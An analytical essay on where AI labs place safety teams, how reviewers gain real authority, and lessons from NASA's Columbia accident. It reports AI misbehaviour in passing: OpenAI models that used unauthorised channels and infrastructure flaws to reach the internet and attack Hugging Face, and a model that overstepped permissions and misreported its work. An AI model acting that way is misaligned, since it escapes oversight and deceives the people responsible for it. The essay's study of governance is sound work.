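*Organizing for Synergies* (Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, 2010) analyses when a company should let one central manager run an activity for several business units. It considers an ordinary commercial company with several product divisions. Standardising purchasing or manufacturing might save the company money, but standard methods suit some divisions badly, and the division managers know best how poor the fit is.

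The company has to motivate its central and division managers to work hard, so it ties their pay to their own results. The central manager then wants too much standardisation because he gets credit for the savings, while the division managers want too little and have a reason to exaggerate its costs. If the company instead rewarded everyone for its total results, they would share information more honestly but have less reason to work hard at their own jobs. Joining functions therefore makes sense when the gains from coordination outweigh the poorer adaptation and weaker effort.

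Monitoring during training is a good candidate for putting under the same executive as training itself. If every training run uses the same monitoring system, safety staff can compare suspicious behaviour across models and engineers maintain only one set of tools. A training lead may object that the system would slow her run by a third. A head of safety who doesn't know the run can hardly tell whether she is right or is protecting her schedule. An executive responsible for both the run and the monitoring has more reason to find out. However, the theory concerns functions that serve a common aim in different ways, so it doesn't cover a unit whose job includes finding reasons not to sell another unit's product.

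*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) addresses that problem and explains why courts and other organisations often let partisans gather the evidence. In its model, a decision-maker can favour one cause, favour the opposing cause, or choose a middle course. Someone has to search for evidence on each cause, which takes effort. The decision-maker can't observe that effort and can tie rewards only to the final decision.

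Suppose a lab can release a model widely, withhold it, or take the middle course of releasing it to a few customers. A search for good evidence in favour of wide release succeeds 40% of the time, and so does a search for good evidence against any release. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the lab takes the middle course. It does the same if both fail.

One neutral investigator could do both searches and receive a bonus whenever her findings move the lab away from the middle course. One search gives her a 40% chance of the bonus, and doing both raises it only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the second search can cancel the result of the first. If each search costs her effort worth $1,000, she will do both only if the bonus is at least $12,500 ($1,000 / 0.08), and the lab will pay $6,000 on average.

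The lab can instead use two advocates and pay each a bonus for winning their own case. An advocate who doesn't search can't win, and one who does wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6) if the other also searches. A bonus of about $4,170 each is then enough to make both search, and the lab pays about $2,000 in total on average. If a search succeeds more than half the time, no bonus of this kind will make the neutral investigator do both searches, because the second would lower her chance of being paid.

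The argument for a separate safety division is weaker when people would look for evidence without a bonus, as many safety researchers would. It also assumes that both sides are equally able to find evidence. In a lab, the capability team has the training logs, the best tools and most of the chips. If the safety side's search succeeds only 10% of the time and the capability side's 40%, the lab will see only the evidence for release 36% of the time and only the evidence against it 6% of the time, even if equally good evidence exists on both sides. A separate safety division with poor access could therefore give the lab false confidence.

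Advocates also have a reason to hide what hurts their case, so somebody else should judge between them. The people who judge finished models can still be paid fixed salaries. But the argument counts against putting both functions under one executive if she settles on a common view before the case goes higher, because the lab then loses much of the benefit of two searches.

Which theory is more relevant depends on the task. Safety and capability staff need each other's knowledge to fix a reward that teaches a model to cheat, so putting them in one team helps. To decide whether the fix worked well enough for a launch, the lab needs someone with a reason to look for evidence that it didn't. That favours a mixture of joint teams and separate reviewers, provided the lab gives the reviewers enough chips and access to look for that evidence themselves.

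### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI has tried several placements since 2023. In July of that year it created the Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would equal 4% of the company's total if the total grew fivefold.

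Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then dissolved their Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into wider research, as Morris (2024) reported. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team had a clear identity and a public promise of computing power, but it still depended on others in the company to provide it.

Several AI safety experts defended the dissolution, telling The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The same article noted that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under the chief executive, Sam Altman, which was a reason for scepticism. Both points could be right, since dissolving a separate safety team can remove both a barrier between researchers and a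 check on the lab's leaders.

The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. According to Fortune (2024), some of its work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, but Brundage didn't say where the other staff would go. Fortune also described Brundage as one of several people who had run into problems at OpenAI over research they wanted to publish.

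A month earlier, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated mission of making such AI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI closed this team too, in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became "chief futurist". He told colleagues in July that he would leave.

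These three teams did different jobs, although critics often list their closures together. Superalignment did long-term technical research, AGI Readiness gave policy advice, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose. None was chiefly responsible for testing models before launch, so their closure is weak evidence about how well OpenAI tests. They shared the weakness of being closely tied to one or two senior people, and OpenAI closed each team when those people left or changed jobs. A small separate unit may stay independent only as long as its leader is willing and able to defend it.

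### The July 2026 move into research

In July 2026, Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment, became the vice president in charge of OpenAI's safety teams. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published in Wired, reported that Saachi Jain had become interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

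In a memo to staff, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. "As a result, we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before," he wrote. *Organizing for Synergies* makes a similar argument: when training teams change models every few weeks, a safety team that waits for a formal handover will always be late. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 that week and acknowledged that it showed worrying misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models, a problem that neither the training teams nor the safety teams could solve alone.

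The main criticism is that Glaese reports to Chen, whose job is research. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by aidatumpoint, argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. The writer is little known, but anyone can check the argument against the organisation chart. Chen's reason for the move, shorter release cycles, can also support the critics, because shorter cycles put more pressure on anyone who might cause a delay. Glaese's background in alignment probably makes her a better judge of a warning than most research executives, but it doesn't change who reviews her performance.

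The move may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a less reliable source that relays a report in The Information, says safety was already reporting to Chen in the spring, after Altman stopped overseeing it directly. If so, safety had already stopped reporting directly to the chief executive by July, and Glaese's appointment mainly added a manager between it and Chen.

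### Whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denied. The two accounts differ more on what to call the change than on who now does the work. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

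Constantin first reported that no single team now had the whole picture, then added OpenAI's denial and noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its story. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information. It understood that the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed it. In July, Engadget had still listed a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year, among OpenAI's staff.

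Even if the company's account is right, losing a dedicated head could matter, because some dangers involve several fields at once. A model that can break into computers, for example, might use that skill to obtain biological data or to escape its developers' control. If three specialists each judge their own area acceptable, someone still has to judge the combination. Jain can do that, but she also has to manage the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and outsiders can't see whether she or someone under her has the time.

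OpenAI has since brought back Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team from its creation in 2023 until mid-2024, when the company moved him to work on AI reasoning. He left in May 2026 and announced in October that he would return to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Pachocki said they would work on the pace and implications of AI progress and on how these should influence the company's strategy. The role gives an experienced safety researcher access to a senior executive, but it is a different job from running the tests.

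In November OpenAI also brought in outside reviewers, signing agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

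OpenAI's terms with Apollo show how hard it is to give reviewers both independence and information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved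 in advance and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

An internal reviewer could read those messages and talk to the engineers over lunch, but OpenAI would decide her next promotion. Apollo's staff can disagree more freely, but they have fewer ways to find out what they should object to.

### The reorganisation and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in the same month that its models attacked Hugging Face. Any change to Preparedness came at the end of July, after the attack, so it can't have been one of the causes.

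The move under Glaese is harder to date, since Wired reported it on 10 July without saying when it took effect. But the events leading to the attack began at least two months before that report. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's timeline begins on 7 May, when the company started a training run for an experimental model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that models running with reduced safeguards had communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. Engineers may have introduced some of those weaknesses long before the reorganisation.

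The attack and the reorganisation may also have had a common cause. Chen's memo described faster training and shorter release cycles, which could have led managers to reorganise the safety teams and also left engineers less time to secure a test environment. In that case the two events would have come close together even if neither affected the other.

There is still some reason to suspect a link. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light. People who are changing managers can easily miss a warning or assume someone else is dealing with it. Because the timing alone can't show that this happened, an investigator would need to find a check that somebody skipped or an alarm that nobody answered, and trace it to a change of responsibility.

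### What other labs have disclosed

Other labs have published less about their structure, and most of what they have published is old. Google DeepMind's structure is the easiest to describe because its own staff have written about it. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, describes a single organisation under Anca Dragan that researched the risks of future systems, tested for dangerous capabilities, and did safety training for the current Gemini models. Safety therefore had its own management, while some of its staff worked directly on the product. In principle, the researchers who studied future risks could learn from the people who trained Gemini without reporting to a product team.

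Anthropic made a "Responsible Scaling Officer" responsible for carrying out its safety framework. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the post. This resembles OpenAI's choice of a research executive, though Kaplan's post concerned the framework and didn't necessarily make him the manager of every safety team. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework.

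Meta moved towards embedding in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to its generative AI group. xAI, by contrast, said in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 that it intended to name a "risk owner" for each of several areas, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A named owner makes it easier to establish who should have acted, but the title alone doesn't give that person staff, chips or protection from the launch team.

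These charts don't show which lab is safest. Google DeepMind's staff described their structure in detail, while xAI's framework only listed intentions, so part of the apparent difference comes from how much each lab disclosed. A fairer comparison would need facts that none of the labs has published, such as how often a safety manager has taken a dispute above the head of research.

### Safety teams that never delay a release

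Safety researchers disagree about whether a safety team should try to avoid delaying launches. Some think it should, because each side then gives up something it values less than what it gets. Capability staff hate it when a safety review delays their release, but they mind much less if the lab gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, which is an enormous amount at a large lab. They mind even less if a whole safety team does good work out of their way. The company also gains some good publicity and perhaps slightly better models.

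Others reply that a team on these terms mostly protects the company's image. They argue that if safety work never affects the schedule, the company has only shown that it will support safety when that requires little sacrifice. They point to Superalignment, which OpenAI dissolved after promising it enough computing power to affect releases. Defenders of the bargain agree that the episode reflects badly on OpenAI, but they think it was also a mistake for the company itself, because breaking the promise lost it more goodwill than making it had gained. In their view, OpenAI should have promised less or kept its promise.

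Separating the kinds of safety work resolves part of the disagreement. A researcher who studies how models represent ideas internally can do valuable work for years without delaying a launch. But if a team that tests models before release has never delayed one, that needs explaining. If each of 20 launches had a 10% chance of a fault serious enough to justify a delay, a team that caught every such fault would have only about a 12% chance of never delaying a launch. If embedded staff had already fixed most faults during training and reduced the chance to 2% per launch, the team's chance of never delaying one would be about 67%. A lab whose testers have never delayed a launch should therefore be able to show the faults that its safety staff found and corrected earlier.

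The bargain is also weak when chips are scarce. If a late training run needs the safety team's 5% share, a team that has agreed never to delay a release has little to offer or withhold. Superalignment struggled to get computing power even though the company had made it a public promise. Such a team has to rely on an executive who will keep the promise even if that slows the training run.

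## Deciding who can delay or stop a training run or launch

A reviewer can have the right to stop a launch and still have little influence over which launches go ahead. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, which comes from having the information needed to make it. For example, a finance director may have to sign every large purchase, but if she can't judge which machine the engineers need, the engineers effectively choose it. A safety reviewer is in a similar position if she depends on the capability team for access to the model.

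### Why a veto needs access

Suppose a lab proposes 100 launches, and ten of the models have a fault serious enough to justify a delay. The capability lead reports six of these faults. He knows about the other four but considers them minor, so he recommends launching. The reviewer can refuse any launch, but the capability team gives her enough access to check only half of the models. On average, she will find two of the four faults.

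She could refuse every model she hasn't checked. That would hold back 47 of the 94 models the lead recommends, and on average 45 of those 47 would be sound. Executives would soon take away a veto she used like this, so she will probably accept the lead's advice on the models she can't check. She has formal authority over all 100 launches, but her own information changes the outcome of only two, and would change four if she had full access.

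A lab that gives a reviewer a veto should also specify what she can see and when. She needs recent versions of the model, the training logs, enough chips to run her own tests, and help from the engineers who know how to get the best performance from the model. If the capability team can withhold any of these until the day before launch, it controls part of her decision. But full access may lead engineers to look less hard for faults themselves, because they expect her to check everything.

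People can also have real authority without formal authority. Busy executives who can't interpret a cyberattack test may approve whatever the testers recommend. The testers, whose role is advisory, then effectively decide most launches, unless an executive cares enough about one to ask for a second opinion.

A decision may not last even when the people making it have a clear formal right to do so. Caputo (2024) recalls in *What AI Labs Can Learn from Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI's board voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive because it believed he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, Altman had returned and the board was being replaced.

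### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on who reviews dangerous models. For OpenAI, the table below combines the current rules with Caputo's account of how appointments and reporting worked in 2024, before OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework. For Anthropic, the table follows version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

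| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | The chief executive, after consulting the board (2024) | Not specified; co-founders have held the officer's post |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the risk assessment, and colleagues who comment on it |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
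| Who can override | The board | The board, through its ordinary powers; the board and the trust must both approve some decisions |
| Who hears about it | The board, if the advisory group passes the case on (2024) | The board and the trust, promptly after the decision |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from several parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reviews whether safeguards reduce severe risks enough and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision. But METR notes in its comparison of safety frameworks that the group itself approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. Threat models determine what testers look for, so approving them may matter more than making a recommendation in the week of a launch.

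Caputo's main concern was that the board depended on people the chief executive had chosen. If the Preparedness team saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board could veto leadership's decisions, but it relied on the team and the group to tell it when a decision might need a veto. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified that the committee had formally delayed at least one model, but outsiders can't tell how many disputes never reached it.

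At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on developing or deploying models, checks whether the work has enough resources, and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Jared Kaplan's predecessor in the post, Sam McCandlish, was also a senior executive, the chief technology officer. An executive of that rank can easily get information from a training team but also has a large interest in the models the team produces.

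Anthropic's main document for judging risk is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether it is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is meant to hold the company to its mission. According to Anthropic (2026), trustees hold no shares in the company, which frees them from one pressure that the executives face. However, they ordinarily hear about a decision only after the executives have made it.

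The board and the trust must both approve the report if an argument about "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Almost any lab could make this argument about almost any model, so it is sensible that the rule makes it slower to use than a claim that the model is safe in itself. But the rule also gives executives a reason to claim that the model is safe in itself instead. Since the officer interprets the policy, he will presumably have a large say in whether the marginal risk argument played a "major" role, and so in whether he needs anyone else's approval.

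Competition also limits what Anthropic promises to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heads up*, the company's February 2026 rewrite means it would no longer halt a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model for as long as necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A reviewer who wants to use the promise must therefore persuade the company that competitors are well behind, as well as that the model is dangerous.

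"Highly capable" here refers to a threshold for automating AI research, such as models being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic may have crossed it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a report that by 10 November the company had changed the filing for its share sale from saying it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to saying it "has met" it. Techkoll's article is AI-written and second-hand, so the claim needs to be checked against the filing.

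Anthropic must reportedly get a full external review whenever it removes important information from the public version of a Risk Report. The trust has to approve the choice of reviewers, a power it gained in April according to Anthropic (2026). But Anthropic may send the reviewers the report up to a week after the board and the trust receive it, and asks for their comments within 30 days. A serious objection could therefore arrive 37 days after the board first saw the report, although Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they can't stop the model.

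Outside readers disagree about how much these procedures are worth. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can use the reports to signal that the whole industry is creating too much risk, even when it decides to proceed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the points at which the executives, board and trust can refuse approval are among the few commitments that matter. But he still sees the policy as a plan that depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time. The board has to approve changes, but it only has to consult the trust.

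Google DeepMind's framework contains conditions for halting both deployment and development, according to METR. It is harder to find out who would give the order. When Stelling and colleagues looked for an executive risk officer in twelve companies' frameworks, they found that only Anthropic's described the role in detail, while those of G42, Cohere and Microsoft briefly mentioned a similar one. Across all the criteria for risk governance, the median company scored 20%, while a company that copied the best practice on each criterion would have scored 75%. Google DeepMind and others could therefore become much clearer about responsibility by adopting their competitors' existing practices.

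### A dispute two days before launch

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, testers report that it broke into six of ten well-defended practice networks. The lab's threshold for dangerous cyber capability is five. The capability lead finds in the logs that two of the six networks contained a password the model shouldn't have been able to see. He argues that these two don't count, so the true score is four. The testers reply that the model might have broken in anyway. They need four days to repair the networks and repeat the test.

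If a launch is set for Thursday at 10:00 and will proceed unless somebody stops it, the testers have until then to persuade someone with the authority to stop it. If that person is travelling or asks for one more analysis, and so doesn't decide in time, the launch goes ahead. A lab with this rule should require a written record of who saw the test result and why they let the launch continue, because otherwise it will have records only of the disputes the testers won.

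If a launch can't go ahead until somebody approves it, the capability lead has to persuade that person. The testers also need a deadline, because otherwise they could block the model by not answering. The lab might give them until Saturday, then send the dispute to someone more senior and hold the launch until that person decides. The approval should record the score, the testers' objection, the reason for overruling it, and any conditions, such as limiting the release to a few customers.

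An informed executive with enough time would make the same decision under either rule. Suppose four days' delay costs the lab $8 million, and releasing a model above the threshold without stronger safeguards would cause $400 million of harm on average. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than 2%, which it surely is after a disputed score of six.

The rules lead to different results when nobody decides in time. If the chance of harm is 30%, launching by default causes $120 million of harm on average, while waiting costs $8 million. For a small update with a clean test record, the chance might be only 0.5%, so waiting would cost $8 million to avoid $2 million of harm on average. A lab could therefore let small updates proceed unless somebody stops them, and require approval for major models and any model whose test results come close to a threshold.

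The lab also has to decide what to do about doubtful results. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under such a rule, the capability lead has to show that the model is below the threshold, not just that the test was flawed. This gives him a reason to help the testers repair the networks, and to check them for stray passwords well before launch week.

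At OpenAI, the advisory group would recommend how to resolve this dispute and the leadership would decide, unless the board's committee intervened. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve the launch if it counted as a relevant deployment decision. But Risk Reports don't accompany every release, so the board and the trust might not see a full report on the dispute for months. Neither lab's outside reviewers could help much within two days unless they had already been following the model.

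A different default makes sense for training runs, because a lab can often pause one for an hour with little disruption, and a dangerous model may do harm before executives can meet. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches, the people who want to continue must produce the evidence.

### Caputo's proposal for independent reviewers

Caputo proposes protecting safety reviewers the way American law protects independent agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can't dismiss them without cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself from interest on the government securities it holds, so politicians can't punish it by cutting its budget.

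If OpenAI adopted the proposal, its chief executive could no longer freely remove members of the Preparedness team or the Safety Advisory Group. The board would approve their appointments instead of only giving its opinion. A separate budget that didn't depend on the company's continued growth would pay for their work. NASA and large banks have given some of their reviewers similar protection.

Caputo accepts that this would slow the company down, because executives would meet more resistance and safety work would use resources that could go to useful products. Most of the delay would come from reviewers being more willing to object, sometimes wrongly. The board would add little delay, since it would ratify appointments rather than individual launches. If protected reviewers delay three more launches a year by a week each, the lab loses three weeks. Whether that is too much depends on how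 many of the three models had a serious fault, so the lab should record this.

The proposal protects a reviewer's job more than her access. Even if nobody can dismiss her, she may receive the training logs too late, or the chief executive could stop inviting her to meetings. The separate fund can pay salaries in a bad year, but reviewers still can't run a large test if the lab has given all its chips to the training team. A lab that adopts the proposal should therefore also reserve computing power for the reviewers and give them direct access to models and logs.

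Protection from removal also makes it harder to replace a reviewer who is careless or objects to everything. The lab could allow dismissal for poor work with the board's agreement, but the board would then need a way to judge that work without relying on executives the reviewer has annoyed. Caputo argues that companies would still need outside regulation even with internal protections.

### One-year terms

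The Safety Advisory Group's members used to rotate every year, which Caputo criticised for leaving little time to build institutional memory. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said a rotating leadership with one-year terms balanced continuity with fresh perspectives.

New members can help because people who have worked with a test for years may stop noticing its weaknesses. Rotation also prevents one person's friendships with the training teams from shaping every decision, and it spreads knowledge of the review process among the company's leaders. A chair who knows she will leave after a year may be more willing to argue because she isn't trying to keep the post.

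But a reviewer needs time to learn what a normal result looks like and whose assurances have proved reliable. If this takes four months, it uses up a third of a one-year term but only a ninth of a three-year term. Experience is especially useful in late disputes like the one over the practice networks. A reviewer who remembers that the same team blamed a faulty test before its last launch, and that the repaired test gave the same result, will ask better questions than a new reviewer.

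Members with short terms also return to ordinary jobs sooner. A member from a product team may delay a launch in March and be working for the person responsible for that launch by September. She has more reason to be cautious about objecting than a member who will stay for three years.

A lab can stagger members' terms so that some new people join each year while the group keeps most of its experience. If six members serve three-year terms and two are replaced each year, the other four will always have served for at least a year. Staggered terms would also make it harder for a new chief executive to replace the whole group at once.

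### Who stopped Astra

OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 are a fairly clear example of a rule written in advance having an effect. Its Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development at the Critical level, which OpenAI couldn't rule out for Astra. Executives presumably had to approve the pauses, but the safety staff didn't have to come up with a reason for them on the spot.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September is harder to interpret. The researchers who had raised security concerns may have persuaded executives who wanted to launch, or the executives may have reached the same view on their own. Saachi Jain's public explanation covers the model's faults, but not who made the decision or whether anyone senior opposed it.

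OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since few customers want a model that oversteps its permissions and misreports its work. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model it had planned to release, but much weaker evidence that a safety reviewer can stop a model that executives and customers both want.

Kolter's testimony is more informative about authority because he said the committee itself had delayed a model. To judge whether the committee has real authority, an outsider would also need to know where it got its information and whether the executives had wanted to launch. If the executives had already agreed to wait, the committee only confirmed their decision.

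Anthropic has also slowed its own work, for example by postponing a step of pre-training. In April it clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require one. This freedom is useful to cautious executives, but it does little for a reviewer who wants a pause when executives don't, because she can't point to a rule that obliges them to stop.

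Labs could make such episodes much easier to judge without revealing technical secrets. For each serious delay, they could publish the date it was first requested, who made the decision, and whether the decision followed the reviewers' advice. They could also publish these facts for requests that executives refused, which would be more useful, though more embarrassing.

### What the law and voluntary agreements require

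California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a careful company can legally bind itself by writing its internal rules into the framework. If the framework required a named officer to approve every launch, the company would risk a fine by launching without her approval. If it only required executives to consider her advice, they could reject it and still comply. Because stricter commitments carry more legal risk, the law also gives every company a reason to promise less.

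OpenAI and Anthropic both handle legal compliance in documents separate from their older safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and its newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how it meets legal requirements. The newer document covers released models, but it covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. Some of the strictest rules on stopping a model during development are therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did not write for regulators.

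In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a similar complaint from Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic created a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Separate documents can be useful because they let a company experiment with ambitious rules without risking a fine for every mistake. But a reviewer who objects to the internal use of a model may then have only the voluntary policy to rely on.

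The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that these companies can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

OpenAI has assigned its European responsibilities to a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Another group company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with the Californian law. Regulators therefore know which company to hold responsible. The Irish board has formal authority, but it will probably depend on the parent company's safety and capability staff for test results, so it could have the same problem as a reviewer without access.

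The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 has no such legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A safety reviewer at one of these companies could cite it when asking the board to review a disputed test, but if the executives refuse, she can't ask a court to enforce it.

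## Giving safety staff independent authority: evidence from spaceflight, submarines and banks

NASA, the US Navy and large banks have tried to protect safety or risk staff from the people whose work they check. Some of their reforms resemble Caputo's proposal to give a lab's reviewers secure jobs and a separate budget. But organisations usually make such reforms after a disaster, when managers are also more careful, money is easier to get and engineers are replacing the part that failed. If accidents then become rarer, it is hard to tell how much these reforms contributed.

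### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA's shuttle programme bought its safety work from the space centres' own safety departments, so its budget determined how much checking it received, and safety staff depended for their jobs on the programme they checked. The safety organisation still looked strong on paper, with a headquarters office signing the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He ran a safety review for headquarters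 before each launch while also advising the programme on safety, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

The shuttle programme was under pressure to launch a new section of the International Space Station on time. According to Warwick, NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. The Board found that the schedule pressure and the cuts gradually led managers and engineers to miss signs of danger. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets. At the next readiness review, managers repeated their earlier reasons for accepting foam loss and went ahead. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team asked to see the analysis behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

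Engineers wanted pictures of Columbia in orbit to see whether the foam had damaged it. Programme managers refused because they thought the pictures unnecessary. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the best means of finding out. They relied on a model designed for debris 1/400th the size of the foam. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at a managers' meeting, and the safety staff at these meetings said very little.

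The Board blamed that silence on the safety organisation's lack of its own expertise and resources. The safety staff may also have believed, like most of the managers, that foam was harmless. Paying them through another department wouldn't have corrected that belief, but giving them their own budget for tests might have. The Board tested how well the wing's panels withstood an impact, and argued that NASA's safety experts should have had the authority to do the same.

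### Who owns the rules and grants exceptions

NASA used waivers to keep flying shuttles with dangerous components that it couldn't redesign or replace. In 2003 its records listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and it had not reviewed more than 36% of those waivers for ten years. The shuttle programme set the technical requirements and granted the waivers, but it was also responsible for cost and schedule. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

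The Board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board also recommended that NASA give its headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

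A technical authority has more power than a safety office that can only object. Suppose a lab requires monitoring of every training run in which a model uses tools, and a training lead wants to switch the monitor off for three days because it slows her run. If safety staff can only object, she can switch it off, and they have to persuade someone senior that doing so is dangerous. If a technical authority owns the rule, she needs its permission first and has to explain why the run will be safe without the monitor.

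NASA had tried weaker reforms before. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but made its head responsible for policy and advice, without direct authority over safety work. In 1990, Congress's auditors pointed out that safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the activities they checked, but NASA didn't change this.

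In 2002, the year before Columbia was lost, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, proposed that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" to every launch, so that it could stop any launch. The Board called this an imperfect solution but agreed that an independent safety function should be able to halt preparations for a flight.

### NASA after Columbia

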